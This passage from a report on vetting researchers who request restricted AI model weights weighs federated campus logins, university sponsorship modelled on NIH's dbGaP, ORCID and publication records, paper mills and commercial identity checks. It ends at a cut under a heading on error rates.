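| High | As for medium, but the university has also examined any security features and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists |

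At the low level, a fake student enrolled at a college could log in normally, and the college would confirm that they were a student. A host should therefore ask for the level as well as the login. The levels describe how the university checked the person's identity when it issued the account. They don't cover later logins, so REFEDS advises services that need high assurance to require a second factor too.

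The statement also gives the person's position in broad terms. The REFEDS rules on keeping positions up to date cover faculty, student, staff, employee and member, none of which means "researcher". "Faculty" is the closest, but a postdoc may be listed as "staff" and a doctoral student as "student", labels that also cover accountants and first-year students. The host still has to find out what the person works on.

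A university can promise that these positions will reflect any change in its records within 31 days or, more strictly, one working day. That period starts only when the university changes its own record. REFEDS sets no deadline for that change, and some universities let faculty keep their privileges for a while after they leave. If a lecturer's job ends on June 1 and the university lets faculty keep their privileges for three months, it changes the record on September 1 and has 31 more days to pass the change on. A host could see "faculty" until early October, even if everyone followed the rules. For a download, this delay matters on the day of approval and at any later renewal. A host could ask for the contract's end date, which the standard statement does not include.

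The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already relies on this system for data it cannot publish openly, such as genetic records. Internet2's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready* explains that, for NIH's controlled-access repositories, the university must release the researcher's basic details, confirm that they used a second factor, and vouch for their identity at the high level. Internet2, which is helping campuses prepare for 2027, says researchers can use their campus login if their university meets these conditions.

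A host could adopt the NIH rule unchanged. More than half of InCommon's members have active NIH researchers, according to Internet2's *Making sure your identity proofing processes are ready*, so many American universities already have a reason to meet its standard. Many US agencies accept the REFEDS high level in place of the federal government's own standard, partly because researchers outside the United States would struggle to meet the federal one.

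### Where federated login is missing

Federated login coverage is patchy outside the large research universities. GÉANT, the European organization for academic networks, runs eduGAIN, which links national federations so that a service that joins one can accept logins from the others. At the end of 2025, eduGAIN connected 83 federations and 6,202 identity providers, the systems institutions use to log their people in, according to GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026).

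Many of those providers do not send the information a host would need. Only 2,125 of them, about 34%, supported the category under which institutions release basic details to research services. According to GÉANT, getting institutions to release such information is one of the biggest barriers services face. A researcher may therefore log in successfully without the host receiving their name.

Only 1,418 providers, about 23%, had adopted the common framework for responding to security incidents. A host that suspects a stolen account may therefore find no one at the university who has agreed to respond. Fewer than half of all the organizations and services in eduGAIN listed a security contact.

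The host cannot easily find out in advance which universities check identity well. According to CILogon, a service that connects research projects to campus logins, there is no list of the institutions that support the assurance standards and no data on how many do. A host would have to check one applicant at a time, and might turn away a professor because their computing department never set up support for the standards.

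Some researchers have no identity provider, including independent researchers, who have no university to log in through. Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania, Togo and Burkina Faso joined eduGAIN only in 2025. Other member countries have very few participating institutions. North Macedonia, for example, had four identity providers listed in eduGAIN in October 2025. Tück (2026) points out in *User identity* that even in Europe, not every institution has joined. People without an identity provider can use a fallback provider, but only for student exchanges.

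Intermediary services can make a login look stronger than it is. Some research projects run their own shared login, which passes on information it collected earlier. GÉANT describes a user who once proved their affiliation through their university and has since logged in with a less secure account. The project may still report the old affiliation. A record may also show that an email address was verified, but not when or by whom.

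A host that uses federated login where it works and an emailed link everywhere else has to ask for more evidence from the people who use email, such as confirmation from a colleague. Otherwise, an impostor can choose the easier check by claiming to work somewhere outside the federation.

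## What does sponsorship by a university official add?

A campus login shows that a university has given someone an account, but it does not commit the university to anything. Under sponsorship, the host also requires approval from a signing official, who has the authority to make commitments for the university. The official agrees that the researcher may have the weights for a stated project and that the university accepts the terms. This lets the host check whether the university will take responsibility for the researcher.

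Sponsorship also means that a second person must approve the request before the applicant receives the weights. Someone who has bought a professor's password can submit a request in the professor's name, but the official who receives it may know the professor or call them. How much this helps depends on what the official does before signing.

NIH uses sponsorship for dbGaP, the genetic database that Özcan and colleagues suggested as a model for restricted weights. Researchers can download the data, so NIH faces much the same problem as a host that gives out weights.

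### How NIH approves a request

According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees of their institution, at about the level of a professor or a senior researcher who oversees a laboratory. Graduate students and postdocs cannot apply, but they can work with the data on a project led by someone eligible to apply.

NIH's system sends each application to the institution's signing official, who usually works in the office that handles research grants. The title varies. At Columbia University (2026), the assistant vice president for sponsored projects signs when researchers submit genomic data to NIH.

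NIH takes the official's details from its own grants system, so applicants outside NIH cannot name a friend as the official. A common reason for rejection is that applicants list themselves as the signing official. A host without a grants system would have to find the right person on the university's website or by calling its main number. FaceBase (2026), a repository of research data, requires the official to be affiliated with the institution, have the authority to bind it legally and use an institutional email address. An impostor who had bought two institutional email accounts could meet the email requirement.

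By approving the request, the university accepts NIH's data use agreement, in which it certifies or gives assurance that:

- the lead researcher is eligible to do independent research and has no known sanctions from the university, funders or regulators;
- the description of the project is truthful and accurate;
- the researcher has followed the relevant laws and university policies, including ethics review where the project needs it;
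- other departments with a stake, such as information technology, have reviewed the relevant rules and agree with their principles.

The request then goes to a data access committee of federal employees. NCBI, the NIH center that runs dbGaP, says the committee checks whether the proposed research fits the limits on the dataset. Some participants, for example, agreed only to research on a particular disease. The committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for changes, and may ask questions if the research could stigmatize a group. It mostly judges the project and relies on the university to know the researcher. A host would need a similar reviewer, since a signing official is unlikely to know whether a project needs a copy of the weights.

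Approval lasts one year. The researcher must then renew or close the project, and the signing official has to approve either step. Researchers who change jobs must close the project before they leave and apply again from the new institution.

NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), which estimates the paperwork involved, reports that NIH received an average of 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 lead researchers over a recent two-year period. NIH's guide for applicants gives no decision times and sets no deadline for the official or the committee. A host should set deadlines for both, because a request can otherwise sit in a university office for weeks without anyone refusing it.

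### What happens after a violation

The university and the researcher must report a violation to NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed written report within three business days after that. NIH can suspend or end access to all its controlled genomic data at any time. If violations recur or the university does not respond, NIH may take further measures against the university.

The agreement gives NIH little financial protection. Each party is liable for losses from its own activities, and neither agrees to cover the other's. OpenAI's biology program has stricter terms, which require organizations to cover some of OpenAI's costs. A host that wants a university to pay for a leak has to write that into the contract, and many universities would probably refuse to sign.

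NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, a low recorded rate of about 0.1%. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes the individual cases. In 14 of them, NIH suspended a researcher for one to six months, in half of those cases because the research went beyond the approved request. Most of the other 24 were mistakes by NIH or the people who supplied the data. The summary lists no suspension of a whole institution. In one case, NIH recommended that the signing official be trained in overseeing projects.

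Later counts use different definitions, so they cannot be added to the 38. NIH told auditors that it had confirmed 40 violations between 2018 and 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported at least 63 incidents since 2007. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over that time.

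All these figures leave out violations that nobody reported. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, NIH learned of violations from researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers. NIH did not proactively audit whether researchers followed its security rules. Someone who deliberately passes on a file will not mention it in a progress update, so the 0.1% mostly measures honest mistakes and is a poor estimate of how often sponsored researchers would leak weights.

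### The *Know Your Scientist* proposal

In *Know Your Scientist* (2026), Feldman, Feldman and Anton propose a similar system for AI models used in biology. They borrow the idea from banks, which must verify who their customers are and then watch for suspicious transactions.

Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity, their position and the legitimacy of the planned use. The host would keep a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. When choosing them, it could consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money, has followed the rules in the past or already works with the host. The standard would be higher for riskier models. A small protein model might be available through many institutions, but a model that can design whole genomes only through a few.

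People without an affiliation could still get access if an institution sponsored them. The sponsor would submit the request, vet the person and the project, and remain responsible for oversight. Misuse would damage the sponsor's standing with hosts. Feldman and colleagues also see a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems too harsh. A university may refuse because it has no procedure for outsiders or nobody with time to supervise one.

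Hosts would also refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws and anyone on government exclusion lists, such as the US Treasury's sanctions list and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations.

Hosts would also tell one another when they revoked someone's access for misuse. Feldman and colleagues argue that a ban has little effect if the person can move to another platform, and that a host may hesitate to ban someone if a competitor will take the customer.

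A shared list also spreads mistakes. If one host wrongly accuses a researcher, every other host may refuse them. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever adopts the system. Hosts should share only confirmed misuse, include the evidence, and let the researcher respond first. They should not share ordinary refusals, because an applicant who submitted an incomplete form would then look suspicious to every host.

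### What remains after a download

The institution's approval is only the first of three parts in *Know Your Scientist*. In the second, the host screens the model's outputs for similarities to known pathogens or hazardous functions. In the third, the host looks for patterns in a user's activity over time. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes started generating sequences like those of a virus, the host would notice the mismatch and investigate. A researcher developing a flu vaccine could generate similar sequences and be allowed to continue after a review.

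Both later parts require the model to run on the host's servers, so a host that lets researchers download the weights would have only institutional vetting to rely on. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their framework requires models not to be open source. They also write that institutional vetting cannot be a complete safeguard on its own, because institutions see little of how researchers use a model.

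The host can replace some of the lost monitoring with annual reports, as NIH does. Like NIH, it can also publish each approved researcher's name, institution and project. Colleagues may then notice if someone's papers do not match the stated project, but thieves could also use the list to find people who have the weights.

### What a signing official may not know

A signing official at a large university may approve hundreds of requests a year for people they have never met. The official can check whether someone is a professor but is unlikely to know what that professor will do at home.

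McIntire describes a case in which sponsorship did little to protect NIH. In April 2018, a management professor at Cleveland State University requested data on about 9,500 children, saying he was studying differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. His collaborator, a graduate student from North Carolina, had called this topic "a sneaky way" to get the data for comparing intelligence between races, according to emails that later came out in a lawsuit. NIH approved the request, and the two analyzed the data on a computer in the professor's home.

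NIH ordered the professor to stop in September 2019 and opened an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved his request for data from a second study of more than 11,000 children. In 2021 NIH suspended him for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given, and the university fired him the next year. He denies misleading NIH. He told university investigators that he had destroyed the data but could not be certain whether the graduate student had made a copy.

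His name, job and employer were all real, so better proof of identity would not have stopped him. The problem was the purpose and who else would use the data. Derrington, in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, adds that the group worked outside any official university role and without ethics board oversight. The project took place on a home computer, where the university could hardly supervise it.

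The second approval also shows a weakness in asking only about "known sanctions". An open investigation may not count as a sanction, so an official could truthfully certify a researcher whom the funder already suspected. A host should ask about open investigations too, although employment law may limit what a university can disclose.

Impostors can also gain access. McIntire reports that in 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained data from the second study by faking an affiliation with an American university. How the researcher did this is not publicly known, so it is unclear whether anyone forged an official's approval. NIH says it has since made changes to prevent similar incidents.

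The university also has more to gain from signing than from refusing. A signature may lead to papers and grants, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people. Up to 2018, NIH punished individual researchers and not their employers, so universities had little reason to worry.

Small institutions may have nobody eligible to sign for an applicant. At a research nonprofit with three employees, the director may be both the applicant and the only person who can sign contracts. NIH sensibly bars applicants from approving themselves, but this leaves the nonprofit without a signing official unless a board member can do it. Independent researchers have no institution to sponsor them.

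### Making the signature count

Feldman and colleagues propose withdrawing access from a whole institution if it repeatedly vouches for problem users or fails to deal with misconduct. This would give administrators a reason to read what they sign, because their colleagues could lose access through a careless approval.

UK Biobank, a British health database, used this penalty in April 2026. It suspended three academic institutions and the individuals involved after finding data on its 500,000 volunteers for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. Alibaba removed the listings before any sales. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that the data came from copies given to researchers at the institutions, which had signed a contract with UK Biobank. A British minister said the institutions, all in China, had downloaded the data legitimately,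 according to Citizen Digital's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*.

The contracts had not prevented the leak, but because of them UK Biobank knew whom to hold responsible. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports that UK Biobank suspended access for all researchers while it investigated, so the response also affected people who had done nothing wrong.

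Suspension is a weaker threat for model weights because researchers who already have the file can keep using it, so the university loses only future downloads. A host that releases one model and plans no others has almost nothing to withhold. A shared exclusion list would make the penalty more serious, because the university could lose access to other hosts' models too.

Hosts also have to decide how many leaks to allow before suspending a university. If each approved researcher has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a university with 150 of them has about a 14% chance of at least one leak, while a college with two has a 0.2% chance. Suspending every institution after its first leak would therefore affect large universities most, however careful they were. But waiting for a second leak makes little sense if the first has already put the weights online. A reasonable compromise is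 to stop new downloads at once and restore them when the university has explained what happened and fixed the cause.

Naming a project leader helps fill gaps in the signing official's knowledge. Under NIH's rules, the lead researcher is responsible for the students and staff who use the data. The lead researcher is also much more likely than an administrator to know them. Naming a leader does not help if the leader misuses the file. For high-risk weights, the host could also ask a department head outside the project whether the work is real, much as the NTI framework suggests contacting a colleague.

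Renewal dates give the university a regular reason to check who still has a copy. When a dbGaP project closes, the signing official reviews the researcher's statement that they have deleted the data. Neither the official nor the host can prove that no copy remains, but an honest laboratory may find one on a former student's laptop.

### Who pays for sponsorship

NIH's paperwork estimate gives the time that each side of a university spends on a request. It uses average wages of $49.01 an hour for researchers and $59.83 for signing officials, which gives these costs:

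| Person | First request | Renewal or closure |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | 45 minutes, $37 | 15 minutes, $12 |
| Signing official | 30 minutes, $30 | 18 minutes, $18 |
| Total | 75 minutes, $67 | 33 minutes, $30 |

An official who approved 300 first requests a year would spend 150 hours on them, or about four working weeks. The cost figures include wages but not benefits or overhead, and NIH based its time estimates on simulations.

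NIH's own costs are harder to compare. It spends about $7.5 million a year on the system, or roughly $1,700 per request. That sum also covers registering new studies and computer hardware and software, but the committee members' time isn't listed among the costs. A host with one file to distribute could spend far less.

Suppose a host's staff cost roughly $60 an hour and spend about four hours checking each new institution and agreeing on terms, then about half an hour on each applicant. If eight people apply from the same university, the host spends an hour, or $60, on each. If only one person applies from a small college, the host spends four and a half hours, or $270. Legal fees would add to both figures. The host therefore has a financial reason to prefer large universities, even if it considers the small college just as trustworthy.

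Sponsorship moves some of the work from the host to the university, which can do it more easily. A university can look up an employee's position in its own records, while a host might need several emails to confirm it. But sponsorship also creates work that neither side would otherwise do. Researchers at the University of California San Diego must complete an extra internal form, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, whenever they need an official's signature. NC State University requires an application to its ethics board, including a data security plan, for each request. Florida State University researchers sign the *dbGaP PI Data Access Certification Form* (2022) to confirm that they have reviewed NIH's terms. This is quick, but it means the university relies partly on the applicant's word.

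Complying with security rules can cost a university much more than having an official sign a request. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told researchers that Wake Forest had to pause access to dbGaP and similar databases while it worked to meet new NIH requirements, which included 110 security controls. The 30 minutes NIH allows for an official to review a request doesn't cover this work. If a host demanded the same protection for its weights, universities would have to pay for it, and those that couldn't afford it would drop out before anyone had vetted their researchers.

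## Can a publication record or ORCID profile serve as a credential?

A university official can confirm that an applicant is a professor without knowing what the professor works on. Published papers help show what that work is. They are public and may go back years, and a reviewer can compare them with the project described in the application. Many researchers also list their papers in an ORCID record, the online profile linked to an ORCID iD. A host that asks for the iD can see someone's papers, jobs and grants in one place, but it has to check who added each item.

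### How an ORCID record is built

Anyone can register for an ORCID profile for free. ORCID, the nonprofit that runs the registry, requires only a first name, an email address and a password. It doesn't collect passport numbers, dates of birth or phone numbers.

ORCID profile holders can enter their own jobs, degrees, grants and publications. With the holder's permission, ORCID's member organizations can also add entries, which ORCID calls trust markers. For example, a university might add a job, a publisher might add a paper, and a funder might add a grant. Each entry shows its source and date.

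Papers can appear in an ORCID record automatically. An author supplies their ORCID iD when submitting a paper, and the publisher includes the iD in the details it sends to Crossref, a shared registry of publications. According to ORCID, the paper then appears in the author's record if the author has allowed such updates.

ORCID does not correct factual errors itself, but anyone can dispute a false entry, and ORCID can lock a record if the holder won't correct the entry. It can also expel a member organization that knowingly adds false information and refuses to correct it, according to *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report by STM, the international association of academic publishers.

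Many honest researchers have no trust markers. Shillum, Petro and Demeranville reported in *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity* that 44% of active ORCID records had one in 2024, so a host that required one would turn away more than half of active record holders. Jobs confirmed by an employer are scarcer. SCImago Labs studied 9,720 institutions with ORCID and found that confirmed jobs were still a relatively small share of the total.

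### Reading the entries

Suppose an invented applicant, Lena Okafor, wants restricted weights to study how safety training changes a model's internal activity. Her ORCID record has five entries:

| Entry | Source shown | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, 2023 | The university | The university confirms the degree |
| Postdoc, 2024 to present | Okafor | Nothing until the employer confirms it |
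| Journal article on why models refuse requests, 2024 | Crossref | The publisher recorded her iD with the paper |
| Preprint on safety training, 2025 | Okafor, using a search tool | The paper exists, but another Okafor may have written it |
| Research grant, 2025 | The funder | The funder confirms the award |

An impostor could register a second record under Okafor's name with a new Gmail address, type in her degree, job and grant, and use the search tool to add both papers. The two records would list the same career, but the impostor would be the source of every entry in the second.

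A self-added ORCID entry isn't a sign of dishonesty. DataCite's *Why don't my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that even a real work gets no trust marker if the researcher adds it with the search tool. A reviewer should treat a self-added entry as a lead, open the paper and write to the email address printed there.

The host should also have applicants sign in to ORCID instead of typing their number, because anyone can copy a number from a public record. Signing in ties the applicant to the record. AI conferences failed to establish that link when they accepted reviewers who were using other people's publications.

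But signing in to ORCID proves only that the applicant controls the record. ORCID doesn't check passports, so the name may be false. It also accepts Google and Facebook logins, so someone who takes over a linked Google account can get into the ORCID record. When STM asked 12 publishers how fraudsters identify themselves, fake accounts with services such as ORCID and Google ranked third of ten methods, though the publishers were giving their best guesses.

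Shillum and colleagues, who work for ORCID, argue that evidence of scholarship is more useful to journals than a government document, which they say helps if you want to sue a researcher "but not for much else". STM, by contrast, would rather have a proven identity with no academic record than an impressive record that might belong to someone else, because a proven identity at least gives publishers someone to hold accountable. STM's argument is stronger for model weights, since a host can do little after a leak except pursue the person responsible.

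### What papers show about their author

A publication record is good evidence that someone is a working researcher. Several papers in the same field over several years suggest sustained work, especially if the co-authors have records of their own. The papers also help a reviewer judge the project. If Okafor has already studied the internal activity of smaller, openly available models, her request is a natural next step. If all her papers are in an unrelated field, such as fish farming, she may still have a good reason for the request, but the reviewer should ask what it is.

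The age and size of a record matter too. STM advises caution with identities created shortly before use. Fraudulent identities tend to have either no history or an unrealistically large one, because the businesses behind them reuse any identity that works, according to Lloyd's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026). A reviewer should also look for retractions, which are easier to match to the right person with an iD. Without one, publishers find it cumbersome to tell whether an author has had papers retracted, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Identifiers Can Help Publishers Do a Better Job* (2024).

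Papers are poor evidence of current employment because they list the author's affiliation at the time of writing, and the author may have left before the paper came out. Papers also don't show whether the author encrypts their laptop or plans to give the weights to someone else.

### Buying a place on a paper

Paper mills are businesses that produce research papers and sell places in the author list. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) covers 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills. The median asking price was $788 for first place on an article, with a range of $57 to $5,631, and $420 for fifth place. At the median price, five first-author papers would cost about $3,940, which is ten times as much as the most expensive university email account on Taobao but still affordable for a state or a serious reseller.

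The advertisements show that the trade reaches technical fields, though the sample is not systematic and doesn't show how many places the businesses sold. One business that appears to operate in India mainly advertised textbooks and patents but also offered places on papers in conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering association.

People who buy authorship of a paper can also get a respectable co-author. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) describes how this works at a Russian company, International Publisher. A researcher with a strong citation record writes an article and keeps one author slot, and the company sells the other two or three. The paper estimates that the slots offered for 2019 to 2021 were worth $2.6 million.

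ORCID's trust markers do not show whether someone bought their authorship. If a journal publishes an article with the buyer's iD, the article reaches the buyer's ORCID record just as a paper they had worked on would. The marker correctly confirms that the buyer is a named author, but not that they did any of the work.

Fraudsters also add well-known researchers to a paper without asking them. The publishers in STM's survey considered false co-authors one of the most common and serious abuses. The named researcher may not notice, because some publishers collect an ORCID iD only from the author who submits the paper. A host relying on a well-known co-author should write to that person, at an address it found independently, and ask whether they worked with the applicant.

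An applicant called David Smith could easily pass a passport check under his own name and then list another David Smith's publications. Both checks would succeed, but the host would mistake him for the other David Smith. Matching the applicant's email address or ORCID sign-in to the papers would catch this, although the ORCID match only works if the publisher recorded an iD.

Some frauds involve whole groups. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) examines the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, whose members cited one another, manipulated their affiliations and thanked a funder that did not exist. A reviewer who checked one member's papers against another's would have found them consistent.

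Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, suggest looking at who publishes with whom. Most real researchers start by publishing with a supervisor and then with the supervisor's colleagues. Porter and McIntosh would not expect this pattern among people who buy authorship. Bought papers also tend to have more authors, since each author brings in money. Papers from one Russian paper mill averaged 3.9 authors, compared with 2.6 across the discipline. These signs are more useful for finding a suspicious group than for judging one applicant, because plenty of honest papers have four authors.

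### How common fake papers are

The best measurements of paper-mill publishing come from medicine. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a program on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and the same number of presumably genuine ones. The program flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 as similar to the retracted articles. Flagged papers also became more common in the most-cited tenth of journals, so publication in a good journal does not guarantee that a paper is genuine.

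A flag indicates similar wording, not misconduct. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole, and believe the problem may be worse in cancer research than in other fields. Neither is strong evidence about AI research.

The program was right about 91% of the time in testing, which is accurate enough for studying a field but not for rejecting an applicant. If 30 of 1,000 papers came from paper mills, and a program correctly classified 91% of the fake papers and 91% of the genuine ones, it would flag about 27 fake papers and 87 genuine ones. About three in four flags would be wrong. Scancar and colleagues tuned their program to reduce false alarms, but a host should still use such a tool only to decide which papers to read.

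### AI-written papers

A language model can draft a plausible paper for almost nothing, so a fraudster no longer has to pay a paper mill or know the field. Papers written only to build a false record are hard to count, but invented references are easier to count and show how much unchecked AI writing gets published.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. They compared the rate of cited titles that did not seem to exist with the rate before language models were widely used, when mismatches came from ordinary errors. From the increase, they estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references.

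Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, got past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, they found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

The number of fabricated references is less certain than the upward trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' work with a study in *The Lancet*, which found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the *Lancet* study verified references that had a standard identifier, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across all kinds of academic references. Both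 found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to The Next Web.

AI conferences have the same problem despite peer review. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

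An invented reference is better evidence of carelessness than of a false identity. Zhao and colleagues found that most papers with invented references had only a few, mixed in with real ones. Before 2023, researchers with such papers on arXiv had published 62% less than comparable researchers, but by 2025 they had caught up. A host that counts recent papers may therefore be measuring how much someone uses AI. Papers from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 are stronger evidence, but requiring them would exclude everyone who started publishing later.

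In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI writing in a paper, such as invented references. After the ban, they must get papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. The ban will not affect a fraudster who deletes the invented references before submitting. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv's staff can judge thousands of cases a year and handle the appeals. He also points out that a paper on arXiv can itself confer status in AI, although arXiv does not peer-review papers.

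### What the publishers' association recommends

STM advises against relying on any one sign of a researcher's identity. In March 2025 it published a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework, which STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* describes as "proportionate and inclusive". Under the framework, a publisher first assesses how much harm a dishonest person could do in a given role. It then offers several ways to verify identity, judges the results consistently, acts on them and learns from what happens.

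*Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, which Northover coordinated, says a publisher needs to know whether people are who they say they are, whether they have done academic work and whether anyone can hold them accountable. A passport check helps with identity and accountability but doesn't show academic work. Trust markers are mainly evidence of academic work. An institutional login can support all three to some extent, and a phone or video call is a fallback for people who can't use the other methods.

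STM would ask more of reviewers than of co-authors, and more of editors than of reviewers, because each role carries more power. Under the NTI framework, checks similarly become stricter for riskier models. A host that followed the framework could accept an ORCID sign-in and one confirmed paper for a low-risk model, and ask for several papers related to the project for a high-risk one.

STM suggests that stronger proof of identity could make up for a missing affiliation or publication record. This works for a journal because editors still read the manuscript, but a host of model weights that accepted a passport instead of publications would know nothing about the applicant's research. The host should ask for other evidence of research, such as a thesis, published code or a supervisor's account of the work.

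The other difference is who commits the fraud. Lloyd, a member of the STM group, argues that most of it comes from businesses that need many cheap identities, so even a small extra cost per identity can make those businesses unprofitable. Someone who wants one copy of the weights needs only one identity and can afford to spend far more on it.

STM's approach has also had little practical testing. Lloyd wrote in April 2026 that relatively little had changed and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses. IOP Publishing requires ORCID iDs from authors and reviewers, but *Publishers need more help to combat malicious academic networks*, an article by its contributor in Times Higher Education, calls this "not enough".

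### How long a record check takes

PhysioNet, a medical data repository run by a laboratory at MIT, has the closest working equivalent. Applicants for its sensitive datasets must complete a course on research ethics, and staff then check their identity and research background. ORCID (2022) reported that staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week. Staff read the entries in an applicant's ORCID record, check who added them, and often ask for a reference. PhysioNet tells applicants in *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) that linking a record can speed up approval.

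Neither account gives the time per application. If each took ten minutes, 350 a week would take about 58 hours. If one in ten needed another half hour for emails or a call, the total would be about 76 hours, or two full-time jobs.

PhysioNet took about two months to link ORCID to its application form, and its code is free for others to use. But each month users linked only about 190 records, while PhysioNet received roughly 1,500 applications. Even if every link came from a new applicant, seven in eight applications had no linked record, and staff had to find the evidence elsewhere.

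Software can do much of the routine work, such as confirming the ORCID sign-in, retrieving a summary of the trust markers, looking up retractions and flagging references that do not seem to exist. Publishers already do this kind of screening on a much larger scale. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports one publisher's account of a new tool that had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Staff still have to decide what the flags mean, and some large publishers employ more than 100 people on research integrity.

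Even checking whether a reference exists can be difficult. After several rounds of automated matching, Zhao and colleagues still could not find about one reference in 65 and had to search for those on Google Scholar. Many unmatched references are real works that were cited with formatting errors or that the main databases do not cover.

A person still has to judge whether the project follows from the applicant's earlier work. For high-risk weights, the reviewer could also spend 15 minutes on a call asking why the applicant chose a method in one of their papers and what went wrong during the research. Someone who bought authorship may have read the paper but is unlikely to know about the experiments that failed.

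## What does a commercial identity check prove?

The email account, ORCID record and list of papers on an application can all belong to someone other than the applicant. In a commercial identity check, a specialist firm compares the applicant's face with the photo on a government document. Banks use these checks to meet "know your customer" rules, and California's community colleges turned to identity proofing to keep out fake students.

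### From document to decision

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five commercial products from start to finish. The steps they describe largely match those in Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*, a payment company's page about its own product:

1. The applicant photographs a passport, driver's license or other government ID.
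2. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the name, birth date and other details.
3. The applicant takes a selfie.
4. A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera, and not a photo or a mask. Active tests require the person to do something. Passive tests only analyze the images.
5. Software compares the selfie with the photo on the document.
6. Some firms will also look up the person's details in government or commercial databases, often for an extra fee.

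Anthropic asks some Claude users to complete such a check, which Persona runs. According to the Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check typically takes under five minutes. Users need a government photo ID, such as a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries.

The document must be the physical original. Anthropic refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots, temporary paper IDs and mobile driver's licenses. It also refuses student cards and employee badges, so the check provides no evidence of where someone works. Users who fail can retake the photo or try another government ID. If they run out of attempts, they can ask Anthropic to review their case.

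### Which assurance level a selfie check reaches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standard that federal agencies follow for identity proofing. The current version, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), has three identity assurance levels (IALs). Organizations that host model weights don't have to follow the standard, but they can use its levels to compare vendors' identity checks.

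NIST also grades the evidence. A student card, company badge or phone account is "fair" and a physical driver's license is "strong". A passport is "superior", provided that the firm validates the digital certificate stored in it. The levels in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* build on these grades:

| Level | Evidence | How applicants show it is theirs | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, which can be fair | A code sent to a confirmed address, an account login or a face comparison, among other methods | Remote or in person |
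| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Similar methods, with stricter rules for strong and superior evidence | Remote or in person |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison; the firm also keeps a biometric sample | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |

An ordinary check of one driver's license and a selfie falls short of IAL2 because it involves only one piece of strong evidence. A photographed passport falls short too, since it counts as strong evidence at best unless the firm validates the certificate. NIST also requires the firm to compare the person's details with an authoritative or credible source. Without that comparison, a license and a selfie do not fully meet even IAL1.

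A host can reach IAL2 remotely in two fairly convenient ways. It can choose a vendor that validates passport certificates, which also works for many foreign applicants because NIST counts international e-passports as superior evidence. Or it can ask for a university or company card as well as a driver's license. The card adds some evidence of affiliation, though the vendor must confirm that both documents belong to the applicant. In either case, the vendor must also validate the applicant's details.

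IAL3 would be hard to apply to researchers around the world. A trained agent has to supervise the session, and an agent in the same room must look for materials such as putty or glue on the applicant. An ordinary video call doesn't qualify. A host might arrange this for 20 approved recipients, but for thousands it would need offices or kiosks in many countries.

### How often the checks are wrong

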